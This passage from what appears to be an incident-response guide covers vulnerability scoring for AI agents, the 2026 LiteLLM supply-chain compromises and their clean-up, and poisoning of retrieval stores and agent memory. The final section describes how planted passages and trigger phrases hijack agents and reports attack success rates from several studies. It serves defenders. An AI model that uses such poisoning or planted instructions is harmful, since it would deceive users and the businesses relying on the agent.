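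Version 0.5 instead averaged the CVSS score with the sum of the factors and multiplied the result by the threat multiplier. OWASP defended the equal weights as a deliberate choice to treat the flaw and the agent as equally important. But averaging could give a severe flaw in a simple system a moderate score. A flaw with a base score of 9.3, under active attack in a system with none of the ten characteristics, would have scored 4.7. Version 0.8 corrects this by scoring it 9.3.

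The new version also replaced one of the ten factors, goal-driven planning, with reliance on natural language. It added the mitigation factor and cut the multiplier for unreported exploits from a suggested 0.91 to 0.50. OWASP is drafting an SSVC decision tree for agents as a separate project, and says people should use it together with the formula.

No score can exceed 10 before the mitigation factor is applied, so strong defences cap the result at 6.7, which is Medium. An analyst can therefore move any finding out of Critical or High by rating the defences as strong. OWASP tries to prevent this by making "weak" the default and asking for evidence to support any better rating, but analysts seldom have time to test defences properly during an incident.

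### Scoring a malicious plug-in

Suppose the retailer's support assistant has loaded a malicious refund plug-in whose code runs on the server at start-up. The closest published example is OWASP's case of a compromised library, so the calculation can use its base score of 9.3 and its factor sum of 6.5. The retailer has no special defences, and the threat multiplier is 1.00 because the attack is real.

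In one version of the assistant, the agent pays refunds by itself. In the other, a clerk approves every payment, which lowers the autonomy factor from 1 to 0 and the sum of the factors to 5.5.

| | Agent pays refunds itself | Clerk approves each refund |
|---|---|---|
| Gap below 10 | 10 − 9.3 = 0.7 | 10 − 9.3 = 0.7 |
| Uplift | 0.7 × 0.65 × 1.00 = 0.455 | 0.7 × 0.55 × 1.00 = 0.385 |
| AIVSS v0.8 | 9.755, reported as 9.8 (Critical) | 9.685, reported as 9.7 (Critical) |
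| Same ratings in the v0.5 formula | (9.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 = 7.9 (High) | (9.3 + 5.5) ÷ 2 = 7.4 (High) |

Removing the agent's autonomy lowers the score by 0.07 before rounding. OWASP tells analysts to treat scores in the same severity band as equal, so under that guidance the clerk makes no difference to severity.

This is about right for one of the plug-in's two routes to harm. Malicious code on the server can copy the provider keys whether or not a clerk approves refunds. The plug-in can also send false replies that persuade the model to pay out money, but the clerk could prevent much of that loss. If the false replies would have caused 90 bad refunds a day and the clerk catches 80, the loss falls by almost nine tenths. A single score for the plug-in hides this difference, so the team should judge the two routes separately.

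Autonomy has a small effect because the formula adds a tenth of the gap between the base score and 10 for each full factor. That is 0.07 points for this plug-in and 0.79 for a flaw with a base score of 2.1, so the agent's characteristics raise the score least for the technically most severe flaws.

The agent factors count for too much when a flaw has low severity. With these factor ratings, even a hypothetical base score of zero gives 6.5, so much of a low-severity finding's score describes the agent rather than the flaw. OWASP recognises this and advises that, when the factors raise a score a lot, teams restrict the agent's tools, memory or autonomy before they work on the flaw. This advice is probably the most useful part of AIVSS for a response team, because restricting an agent's tools is often quick.

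The uplift also bunches OWASP's ten worked examples near the top of the scale. Their CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4, with three Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. After the uplift, seven are Critical and three are High. OWASP chose the examples to illustrate serious risks, so they aren't a fair sample of real findings, but a scheme that rates most issues Critical does little to help a team decide what to fix first.

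### Would two analysts agree?

A score is useful for ranking only if different people would give the same compromise roughly the same number. OWASP said in version 0.5 that it chose a three-point scale for the factors to make ratings repeatable, but its examples in version 0.8 suggest that the scale doesn't do so.

Under the scoring guide, autonomy depends on whether the agent can act without a human's approval. In the compromised-library example, however, OWASP rates autonomy at 1 because the malicious code runs without human review, which describes the malware rather than the agent. If a clerk approves every refund, an analyst would score the plug-in's autonomy at 0 using the guide but at 1 using the example.

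One such choice can change the severity band. In another example, an attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goals through conversation. The base score is 2.1, but OWASP's ratings raise it to 7.1 (High). They include a full point for self-modification because the agent updates its own goal. The guide reserves a full point for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or generate and run code, and gives half a point to those that can change only their own prompts or settings. Half a point seems at least as defensible here, and it would lower the score to 6.7 (Medium).

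The CVSS part of the calculation leaves room for disagreement too. OWASP tells analysts to count harm to every system a compromised agent can reach. Its library example records no harm to other systems, even though it assumes that the attacker takes over the agent's identity and that the library may affect other agents. An analyst who followed the instruction and rated the harm to other systems as High would get a base score of 10.0. The gap would then be zero, so none of the ten factors could change the result.

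These cases show that the rules allow different answers, but not how often analysts would disagree. OWASP's contributors had months to prepare their examples, whereas a response team may have ten minutes. A team can easily test its consistency before an incident by having two people separately score the same three past cases. If their scores often fall in different bands, the team should write down how it will answer the disputed questions.

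### Arithmetic on ranked labels

CVSS scores are ordinal, so they rank flaws but don't measure the distance between them. A flaw scored 8 is worse than one scored 4, but there is no reason to think it does twice the harm. Averaging, adding and multiplying scores are valid only if the distances between them are meaningful.

OWASP acknowledges this in version 0.8, where it describes AIVSS scores as ordinal and tells analysts not to average them across findings. But its formula subtracts the CVSS score from 10, multiplies the remainder by a sum of ranked ratings and adds the product to the CVSS score. If a step from 5 to 6 doesn't mean the same as a step from 9 to 10, "65 per cent of the gap" between the CVSS score and 10 has no clear meaning. One could fairly defend the formula as a rule of thumb, but that defence requires checking its rankings against the harm that incidents caused. OWASP's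 ten examples can't provide that check because they are hypothetical.

The formula also does less reordering than OWASP claims. It says that the uplift can significantly reshuffle findings, and this is true when they come from different agents or when an analyst rates the factors differently for each flaw. But suppose a team rates its agent once and uses those ratings, with the same multiplier and mitigation factor, for everything it finds there. The formula then becomes a straight line:

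AIVSS before mitigation = (1 − k) × CVSS + 10k, where k = (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

A linear function with a positive slope preserves the order of scores. With k at 0.65, it shrinks the differences to 35 per cent of their size, so two findings 3 points apart on CVSS end up about 1 point apart. This version of AIVSS therefore ranks several compromises in one deployment in the same order as CVSS, but with their scores closer together.

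*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* gives two formulas for combining CVSS, EPSS and SSVC, one that adds the weighted values and one that multiplies them. Both require someone to turn SSVC's labels into numbers, and the choice of numbers can decide the ranking even when it keeps the labels in order. For example, one flaw might have a CVSS score of 9 and the label "Track", and another a score of 6 and the label "Attend". If the four labels count as 1, 2, 3 and 4, adding the label's number to the score gives 10 and 9, so the first flaw ranks higher. If they count as 1, 4, 7 and 10, the totals are 10 and 13, so the second ranks higher.

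*AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, a web tool that combines an AIVSS assessment with CVSS, avoids arithmetic for this reason. For each AI system, an analyst records whether each risk factor is present, absent, uncertain or not yet evaluated. The tool drops the absent factors, sorts the rest by status and then by CVSS band, and numbers the list.

Sorting is sounder than adding, but someone still has to decide what to sort by first. This tool puts status first, so a confirmed factor linked to a Low flaw ranks above an uncertain one linked to a Critical flaw. That order is poor for an incident, where a suspected backdoor in a model that can transfer money may deserve an hour of investigation before anyone fixes a confirmed minor problem.

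### CoSAI's criteria and its fixed values

CoSAI's framework deals with incidents rather than vulnerabilities, so its criteria are closer to what a response team needs. Under the framework, teams triage by severity, "blast radius" (how much of the system and how many people a compromise can affect), regulatory exposure and the impact on patients or customers. In its more detailed workflow, the team confirms the incident, estimates its extent and which users and data it affects, and assigns a priority based on impact.

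The mention of regulation is useful because CVSS, EPSS and AIVSS leave it out. As CoSAI notes, all 50 US states have data breach notification laws, and the EU sets strict time limits under several laws. A team may therefore face a legal deadline for reporting a leak of customer data even after the leak has stopped. That deadline is for reporting, though, so it shouldn't pull every engineer away from a compromise that is still doing damage.

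CoSAI gives no weights or thresholds for its four criteria, so it doesn't settle whether a moderate leak affecting 10,000 customers should come before a severe one affecting ten. Two teams that follow the framework could therefore rank the same incidents in opposite orders. The criteria also leave out how quickly the harm is growing and whether it can be undone, though a team can add both.

The framework's sample playbooks don't fill this gap. The one for poisoned training data has a priority of 2, a severity of 75 and an impact of 60. It uses CACAO, a standard format for machine-readable security playbooks, whose field definitions are easy to misread. Priority ranks the playbook against others, with 1 the highest. Severity is how serious the conditions it addresses are, and impact is how much running it disrupts the organisation. An impact of 60 out of 100 therefore looks high for this playbook,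 which only scans a dataset and asks a person to review the results.

None of the three values depends on where the poisoned data are. The severity is 75 whether old support chats are in an archive that nobody trains on or in a job that will put a new refund model into service tonight. The playbook lets users change the dataset's location and the anomaly threshold, but it has no rule for changing the severity.

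The playbook has to contain some numbers because it is a sample, and CoSAI expects organisations to set their own. Its table of responsibilities has the security operations centre define severity, impact and priority, and makes product managers accountable for that work. The danger is that a team imports the file into an automated system and never changes the defaults. The next two playbooks in CoSAI's library, for prompt injection and memory injection, do not include these values, so software that sorted incidents by these fields would have nothing to compare the 75 with.

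### What changes once the attacker is inside

Many of the inputs to these schemes concern whether an attack will happen and how hard it would be, and both questions are already settled once a compromise is confirmed.

| Scheme | Inputs that no longer help | Inputs that still separate compromises |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 | The five questions on how hard the attack is; the threat metric | Impact on this system and others; environmental adjustments |
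| EPSS | The whole estimate | None |
| Known exploited catalogue | The whole listing | None |
| SSVC (CISA's tree) | Exploitation; usually automation | Technical impact; mission and well-being |
| AIVSS v0.8 | Threat multiplier; attack difficulty within the CVSS score | Impact within the CVSS score; agent factors; mitigation factor |

The inputs on attack difficulty can waste an analyst's time and, worse, make a live compromise look less severe than it is. In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee poisons the document store of a public relations agent, causing the agent to leak company data. The CVSS score is only 5.8, partly because the attacker needs high privileges and a complex method. Those requirements are good reasons to expect few such attacks, but they don't make the leak any smaller once the employee has succeeded.

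Evidence about exploitation still has two uses. If the team only suspects a compromise, finding a flaw from CISA's catalogue on the affected server makes the suspicion more plausible. If the attacker came in through a known flaw, the team has to close it before restoring the system, or the same attack may succeed again. FIRST advises that direct evidence of exploitation should override an EPSS estimate, so setting EPSS aside for a confirmed compromise is consistent with its intended use.

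The scores also omit time, which is a more serious problem. OWASP's examples of a compromised library and a poisoned document store score 9.7 and 8.9 with the default threat multiplier. If both are live attacks, the multiplier becomes 1.00 and the scores rise to 9.8 and 9.0. Both are then Critical, so they rank equally under OWASP's rule.

Suppose malicious code of the first kind copied the retailer's keys on Monday, and the team has since replaced the keys and isolated the server. A poisoned returns policy is still causing 90 bad refunds a day. Most people would work on the refunds first. AIVSS can partly reflect this, because an analyst who counts the new keys and the isolation as a strong mitigation would lower the malicious code's score to 6.5. But the mitigation factor describes the strength of defences, and the formula has no term for whether a compromise is still causing harm. The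 refunds would also get the same score if there were nine a day or 9,000, as long as the analyst chose the same impact ratings.

CVSS 4.0 handles reversibility slightly better, with an optional metric called Recovery that records whether a system recovers by itself, needs someone to restore it or cannot be restored. FIRST classes the metric as supplemental, so it doesn't affect the score. It also covers only whether the system can resume service after an attack, so it wouldn't capture a leak of customer records if the retailer could restore the assistant in an afternoon.

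## Malicious packages, container images and model files that run code

Malicious code running on a server usually belongs near the top of the remediation list, because it can act without being retrieved or triggered and may take only minutes to copy every credential it can reach. Those credentials may give access to other systems, so the harm can spread well beyond the first host.

Gateways are especially valuable to attackers because they can hold keys to several model providers at once. According to TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*, the security company Check Point warned that these keys give "direct, billable access to AI providers with no further authentication required". The warning was about two vulnerabilities in the LiteLLM gateway, but it applies equally to malware on the same machine.

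Criminals can start using an exposed key almost at once. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) describes an experiment in which the security firm Permiso deliberately published a key to its own Amazon Web Services (AWS) account on GitHub. Within minutes somebody was using it to run a sexual chat service, which made more than 75,000 successful calls to language models in two days. Permiso's key was public, whereas thieves with thousands of stolen files have to sort through them first, so a response team may get a few hours but shouldn't count on that.

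### What can carry code

| Artifact | When the attacker's code can run | What to establish first |
|---|---|---|
| Package | During installation, on import, or whenever its programming language starts | Which hosts installed the bad version, and when |
| Container image | When a container starts | Which digest each host ran |
| Model file in pickle format | When a program loads the file | Which machines loaded it, and with what settings |
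| Model file in safetensors format | Never from the file itself | Whether Python files came with it |
| Tool server on the company's own machine | When it starts, and at every call | Which files and logins it could read |
| Agent skill | When the agent runs its scripts or follows its instructions | Whether the agent could run commands |

Model files that run code surprise people most, because they look like data. Python's pickle format stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it, and those instructions can call functions on the machine that loads the file. A pickled model can therefore install malware as it loads. Recent versions of PyTorch block most such calls by default, so the team should find out which version and settings the server used. Converting a suspect file to a safer format may require loading it, which the team should do only on an isolated machine.

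A safetensors file holds a model's weights and a short description of how they are arranged. Loading it runs no code from the file, although the weights may still contain a backdoor. Some models also come with Python files that define their architecture, and a loader set to trust those files will run them whatever format the weights are in.

A tool server is a program that offers functions to an agent, such as sending an email or paying a refund. A malicious one can steal credentials when it starts, as a malicious package does. It can also work normally while sending the attacker a copy of every email. The harm then grows with each call until the server is disconnected. If an outside company runs the server, its code can't read the customer's files directly, but it receives everything the agent sends.

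Agent skills are folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular task. The scripts run with the agent's permissions. The instructions can do as much damage by telling the agent to download and run something, and a scanner that inspects only scripts will miss such instructions. If the agent can run commands on its host, the team should treat a malicious skill like a malicious package.

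### March 2026: from Trivy to LiteLLM

The first of two attacks on LiteLLM in 2026 began with Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security. According to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026), the criminal group TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish a compromised version of Trivy on 19 March. LiteLLM's build system automatically installed this version, which stole the tokens LiteLLM used to publish on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public registry for Python packages. On 24 March the group used those tokens to publish two malicious LiteLLM releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

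In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name three weaknesses that made the compromise possible. The build system ran every step in a shared environment, so the Trivy scanner worked alongside the release process. That environment held long-lived publishing credentials as variables, although the scanner needed none of them. Nobody had pinned Trivy to a fixed version, either.

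Both malicious LiteLLM releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, collected environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens and SSH keys. The malware encrypted this data and sent it to a lookalike domain, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). According to Willison's *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (2026), the malware in 1.82.7 ran only when a program imported the affected part of the package, whereas installing 1.82.8 was enough. The later release added a start-up file that Python processes whenever it starts, even for an unrelated program.

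The malware also tried to spread by placing privileged containers on every machine in a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that run containers together), according to an analysis by the security firm Endor Labs cited in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*. A team that found the package on one machine therefore had to check the whole cluster. The malware could also install a service that fetched more programs later.

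A programming mistake in the malware helped to expose the attack. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the start-up file launched a new Python process, which ran the start-up file again, and so on until the machine ran out of memory.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, and Help Net Security quotes the same figure from Hudson Rock, a firm that later studied the stolen data. PyPI's *Incident Report* gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with the first user report arriving after 1 hour and 19 minutes. PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI runs the registry and imposed the quarantine.

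The download count also supports PyPI's figure of 152 minutes. PyPI recorded over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Over 40 minutes, that would be nearly 3,000 a minute, well above the normal rate of about 1,700 for all versions of LiteLLM. Over 152 minutes it is about 780, from which PyPI concluded that 40 to 50 per cent of installations were fetching the newest version automatically. Downloads don't equal victims, though, because one automated build system may install a package hundreds of times a day.

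The longer window matters when a team searches its records. If the upload was at 10:39, PyPI quarantined the packages at about 13:11. LiteLLM shared scripts for finding affected build jobs, but by default they search only up to 12:44. A team that changed only the date in the scripts would have missed the last 27 minutes of the window.

In August, nearly five months after the attack, Hudson Rock obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen data, containing 433,909 files. The firm matched 118,829 dumps from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung and Cisco. CloudSEK, working from a separate dataset, also counted close to 2,500 organisations, but stressed that these were exposures, not confirmed breaches. Many files had passwords or keys but nothing to identify their owner, so a company missing from the list may still have been exposed. A company that left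 its keys unchanged in March could still have been at risk in August.

### October 2026: an unrevoked key and a signed release

LiteLLM's second compromise of the year began on 27 May, when someone added a configuration file to a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to a deployment of LiteLLM's experimental platform for running agents. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, write that their colleagues at LiteLLM soon removed the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.

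An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after the leak. The platform held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, which gave the attacker control of all the company's repositories. The attacker then ran build jobs to steal more secrets and obtained two engineers' tokens. Activity on other internal systems suggests that the attacker mainly wanted keys to model providers.

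The attacker next tried to make LiteLLM's release system fetch its source code from a malicious repository. Approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker switched them off with the owner's token. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to speed up bug fixes, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had tokens for both roles. Jensen and Wang concede that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the office-device rule anyway.

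On 21 October, LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026). The public source code for that version was clean. ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026) reports that GMO Flatt Security, a Japanese firm, found three extra files in the published package. Starting Python in the affected environment ran them, even if the program never used LiteLLM.

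The new malware had more safeguards than March's. It set a variable to stop itself from running twice, which probably also avoided the memory crash, and left a marker so that it wouldn't repeat the first collection. Its 16 modules searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys, saved browser passwords and logins for AI coding tools. It also queried LiteLLM's database for provider keys. A second program checked a file on GitHub every hour for an address to download more code from. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, the file was empty when researchers at Socket, a supply-chain security firm, looked at it on the day of the attack. The attacker could have added an address later.

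Outside security firms spotted the compromised release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). LiteLLM learned of it about 80 minutes after publication. PyPI offered the package from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, and Docker Hub, a public registry of container images, served the bad build from 11:46 to 14:20. Jensen and Wang say the images took longer to remove because the company had to wake the people with access to the registry.

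*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz, a cloud security company, put the number of downloads at about 49,000, or about 470 a minute. Socket's figure of 23 million downloads a week implies a normal rate of nearly 2,300 a minute, so roughly a fifth of installations may have been fetching the newest version, compared with almost half in March. Perhaps some users had learned to pin their versions. But The Vanguard USA (2026) traces Wiz's count to ClickPy, a download-statistics service, so it isn't strictly comparable with PyPI's own figures.

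Wiz also saw the attacker test stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they could reach, a usual first step in "LLMjacking", where criminals run models at a victim's expense. In a few environments the attacker also listed users, roles and access keys. Martin says the tests began within about four and a half hours of the upload, whereas Help Net Security counts the same interval from when the data left victims' systems. By Martin's timing, a team that learned of the compromise when PyPI froze the package had less than three hours to revoke its keys before the tests began. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October, so the evidence for theft and testing is much stronger than the evidence for large losses.

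### What the attacks mean for ranking

Escaping one attack on a supplier is little reason to give the next one a lower priority. A team that ran LiteLLM's official Docker image could take the March incident off its urgent list, because that image used pinned dependencies and didn't rely on the malicious PyPI packages. In October the same team might have been running the malware, because the tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to the bad build. Kubernetes normally fetches an image tagged "latest" again whenever it starts a container, so a routine restart could have installed it. Enterprise customers who used LiteLLM's private registry were unaffected.

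Waiting before installing new versions would have helped both times. PyPI recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore packages younger than, say, three days. GMO Flatt says the three-day quarantine in its own product protected users in October. The firm is promoting its product, but the claim is plausible because the malicious package was on PyPI for less than two hours. A cooldown can also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises pairing it with a vulnerability scanner and making exceptions.

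A valid signature is a poor reason to lower a finding's priority once anyone has reported the build as malicious. It shows who signed the build, but the signer's pipeline may have been compromised. After March, LiteLLM began signing its Docker images with Cosign so that users could check whether an image came from the project. This protects against someone who steals a registry password and uploads a fake image. In October, however, the attacker controlled the release system itself, and the malicious image carried a genuine signature.

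According to Help Net Security, the build record named the source repository as "Berri-AI/litellm", when the real one is "BerriAI/litellm". A person could easily overlook the extra hyphen, but an automated rule that accepts only the correct name would have rejected the image. LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and in November moved to signatures that need no stored key. Neither change invalidates the old signature on the bad image, so teams should block that image by its digest.

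Early explanations also proved unreliable. LiteLLM first suspected that the October attacker had entered an internal deployment through a recently patched vulnerability and taken the tokens from its logs. Two days after the attack, Jensen and Wang traced the entry to the leaked master key and warned that some earlier updates had been wrong. A company running its own LiteLLM gateway could reasonably have taken the first explanation as a warning about its own software and sent engineers to patch it while stolen keys still worked.

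To rank a compromise, a team needs the affected versions, the times of the attack and the advice on credentials, but not the full story of how the supplier was breached. Where published times conflict, the team should search the longest plausible period first, since checking a few extra build jobs takes little effort. Many teams will hear of an attack only after the registry has removed the package, so they usually have to revoke keys before cleaning up the installation.

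### Cleaning up in the right order

Checking for the malware can trigger it. Many engineers would start with "pip show litellm", which LiteLLM recommended in March. Pip is a Python program, so running it on a host with LiteLLM 1.82.8 or 1.107.0 starts Python and may run the malware again. It's safer to look for the package's folder and the known malicious files from the command line without starting Python, or to examine a copy of the disk on another machine.

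The team should first cut the host off from the network and pause the affected processes. Pausing stops the hourly downloader while preserving memory, which may show what the malware collected. Shutting the machine down erases it, and restarting may run the malware again. If many containers are affected, the team can pause one or two as evidence and stop the rest.

The team should then copy the disk, memory and logs before deleting anything. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* relays the company's advice for the October attack, which was to delete the malicious files from the command line, end the background process and preferably rebuild the environment. Deleting files in place makes sense on a host that has to stay in service, but if the team is going to replace the host anyway, it gains little and destroys evidence. The team should store the copies where the stolen credentials don't give access,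 because the October attacker also used one of the compromised accounts to delete records of the release.

Revocation shouldn't wait for the copying. Once the host is isolated, one person can make the copies while another disables the credentials. LiteLLM advised victims of the March compromise to treat every credential on an affected system as stolen. That includes credentials stored there by accident. For example, LiteLLM also disclosed in March that a separate bug could write users' API keys to its spending logs in plain text.

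All these credentials need to be revoked at the same time. Aqua has said that after an earlier breach of Trivy it replaced its credentials but didn't revoke the old ones all at once, so the attacker may have used one that still worked to obtain the new ones. That incomplete clean-up led to the stolen credentials behind the March release of Trivy, and therefore to the attack on LiteLLM.

Suppose the retailer's gateway could read twelve keys, one of which opens the secrets manager where the company stores all its keys. If the team replaces one key an hour and replaces that one last, the attacker can read each of the other eleven replacements as it appears. The team should first disable the keys that can read or create other credentials, then immediately disable the rest, and only then issue replacements from a clean machine. This will take the assistant offline for a while, but otherwise the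 team may have to replace all the keys again.

Creating a new key doesn't always disable the old one, so someone has to confirm that the old key no longer works. Temporary cloud sessions can also outlive the key that opened them and may need to be revoked separately. In October, LiteLLM removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was confident the attacker hadn't touched, and assumed the attacker had taken every other key and token.

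The team should then rebuild from a clean operating system or base image, not a snapshot taken since the malicious package arrived, install a version from before the attack (1.106.2 in October), and pin it by digest. After an attack like March's, the team also has to remove any containers and services that the malware placed elsewhere in the cluster, and replace any machines it can't confirm are clean. The team should put new credentials on a host only after the rebuild.

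Finally, the team reviews all use of the old credentials between the earliest possible theft and their revocation. It should look for unfamiliar users, new access keys, unusual model calls and unexpected charges. An attacker who created an account during that period may still have access through it. The logs may be incomplete. None of the AWS customers whose accounts Permiso investigated had turned on full logging of model activity, and AWS didn't record prompts or outputs by default. If the stolen credentials allowed someone to publish software, the team must also check its own recent releases, because its customers may have been compromised too, as LiteLLM's were after the Trivy compromise.

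### What counts as proof of removal

A clean scan of the original host is weak evidence that it is safe. IT-Administrator notes that failing to find the known October files doesn't rule out a compromise, and the downloader could have installed something that no published list describes. Uninstalling the package is even weaker evidence, since other programs can remain and stolen keys can still work.

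Stronger evidence comes from the replacement host and the accounts the old host could access. The running image should match a digest that someone has checked against trusted source code. LiteLLM made a check of this kind after the March attack, comparing 20 earlier PyPI releases with its Git repository and publishing their fingerprints. Each old credential should fail when the team tries it from an isolated machine. Account logs should show no unexplained activity since revocation, and every user, key and scheduled job should have a known owner. Passing all these checks means only that the attacker has probably lost access.

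### When a malicious package can wait

A malicious package that a company never installed belongs at the bottom of its remediation list. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package in a campaign that also hit more than 170 JavaScript packages. LiteLLM can send requests to Mistral's models, but it contacts Mistral directly over the internet and doesn't install or import the package, so LiteLLM could not have run the malware. LiteLLM told users they didn't need to do anything unless they had installed the package separately.

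A downloaded file that nothing has loaded can usually wait too, as long as the team blocks it from running. A host that installed LiteLLM 1.82.7 but never imported it could reasonably be ranked below one with 1.82.8, because any use of Python triggered the malware in 1.82.8.

An installed malicious package can also go to the bottom of the priority list if its host has no secrets and no outbound access, but both conditions need checking. Kubernetes puts a login token in each container by default, and cloud machines can often obtain temporary credentials without storing any in a file. A developer's laptop may have no provider keys but many logins saved in the browser, which the October malware tried to steal. The firewall logs used to check outbound access have to cover the time when the malware ran.

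If only one of these conditions holds, the finding should rank lower, but not last. A host with internet access but no secrets can still give an attacker a way into the internal network. A host with secrets but no internet access may leak them if someone later relaxes the firewall, so the team should remove the package first.

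## Poisoned retrieval stores and agent memory

A planted passage can do harm each time a query retrieves it, until someone blocks it. The harm therefore tends to build up gradually, and a team with good logs can count it.

### How a planted passage takes effect

Suppose an attacker adds a page to the retailer's shared drive, and the document feed copies it into the retrieval store overnight. To reach the prompt, the attacker's text has to outrank the genuine passages. The attacker can easily achieve this by starting the text with a question customers are likely to ask, such as "Can I return a kettle without a receipt?" The text's vector, the list of numbers that the search compares, is then close to the vectors of similar customer questions. Once the passage is in the prompt, the model may repeat its claims or follow its instructions.

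Planted text can contain false claims, such as that the retailer refunds anything within five years, or instructions, such as to approve a refund and not mention the reason. False claims mostly corrupt answers, while instructions can drive tools or leak data. But false claims can also trigger actions. An assistant that uses the returns policy to decide who gets a refund will pay out under the false five-year rule, and a filter that looks for commands will miss it. When judging severity, the team should ask which decisions depend on the passage as well as whether it contains an instruction.

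Some planted passages make the assistant refuse to answer. These refusals look like a fault in the model, so the team may not suspect the documents at first.

### The early attacks

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) introduced the basic attack. Each planted text contains the target question, so that the retriever fetches it, and a paragraph supporting the attacker's answer. With five such texts per question in a store of millions, the attack succeeded 90 per cent of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question and still reported better results than existing attacks.

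AgentPoison, also from 2024, adds a trigger phrase. The attacker plants records in an agent's memory or document store and tunes the phrase so that requests containing it retrieve those records. The effect resembles a backdoor in the model, but the hidden behaviour comes from the planted records and the model's weights are unchanged.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran both attacks on the same undefended pipeline in *Who Taught the Lie?* They used five stores of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, planted five texts per target question and had the application retrieve five texts for each question. The simpler version of PoisonedRAG succeeded on 86 to 98 per cent of target questions, and a version of AgentPoison adapted to force refusals succeeded on 89 to 93 per cent. Five texts are less than 0.0002 per cent of even the smallest store, but they can fill all five places for retrieved text in the prompt.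 A large store therefore gives little protection unless it holds many genuine passages close to the same question.

MINJA, a memory-injection attack published in 2025, works without access to the memory store. The attacker chats with the agent as an ordinary user and gets it to write malicious records into its own memory. The agent later retrieves those records when handling other users' requests.

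*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the MINJA attack on two agents. The poisoned records were designed to make a question-answering agent shift its answer labels whenever a question contained the word "food", and to make a shopping agent choose one particular product when asked for a toothbrush. The attack succeeded on 50 to 70 per cent of the questions and, counting only completed purchases, 80 to 83 per cent of the shopping tasks. However, poisoned records made up 20 per cent of the question-answering agent's memory and 15 per cent of the shopping agent's, shares that would be hard for one attacker to reach in a busy system.

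### Results on current models

Most of those tests used models from 2024 or earlier. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model, with five open-source memory systems. They added malicious text to one tool result in an agent's first session, then let the agent carry on with ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The attacker did nothing more, so any later effect had to come through memory.

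With untuned texts, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 8 to 21 per cent of later tasks. Yang and colleagues then had a stronger model rewrite the texts for each memory system, with these results:

| Memory system | Runs that stored the poison | Later tasks that fetched it | Later tasks in which the attack worked | Runs with at least one later success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% |
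| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% |

Whether a memory system stores poisoned text is a poor predictor of harm. Graphiti stored the poison every time but had the lowest attack success rate, because its search returns short facts about relationships, which often omit the poisoned text. It also had the lowest rate with three other models.

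An analyst who replays the original session and sees nothing wrong can't dismiss the stored text as harmless, because it may take effect later. With Graphiti, the tuned text worked immediately in only 4 per cent of runs, but it worked later in 30 per cent.

A fuller memory weakened the attack. When Yang and colleagues started with about 50 earlier conversations in memory and mixed the four kinds of task, the attack worked in at most about 5 per cent of later tasks, and never with Letta, which had been the worst affected. But it succeeded in at least one later task in 45 per cent of the runs with Memora, so a low rate per task can still affect many users.

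Results for defended pipelines are older and not encouraging. One common filter flags text that a language model scores as unlikely. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it missed essentially every planted text on one dataset under all nine attacks, though it caught some attacks well on another. They also note that RobustRAG, a defence that answers from each retrieved passage separately and combines the results, fails when the attacker controls more than half of those passages. MemoryDojo left defences for future work, so its figures describe a current model without special protection.

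### Which results transfer to a real system

Whether an attack would work in another deployment depends first on who can write to the store. A planted passage suggests a stolen account or an insider if two editors publish every policy, but any customer could have written it if the store also takes in support tickets. MINJA also needs a memory that several users share, since the attacker's records would otherwise be retrieved only for the attacker. Separate memories don't protect a customer whose agent reads a malicious email or web page, though, because the agent may save the malicious instruction to that customer's own memory.

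An attacker's knowledge of the retriever seems to matter much less. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of PoisonedRAG that uses the embedding model's parameters to tune the planted text. It succeeded on 77 to 98 per cent of questions, no better overall than copying the question into the planted text. Keeping the choice of embedding model secret is therefore a weak reason to lower a finding's priority.

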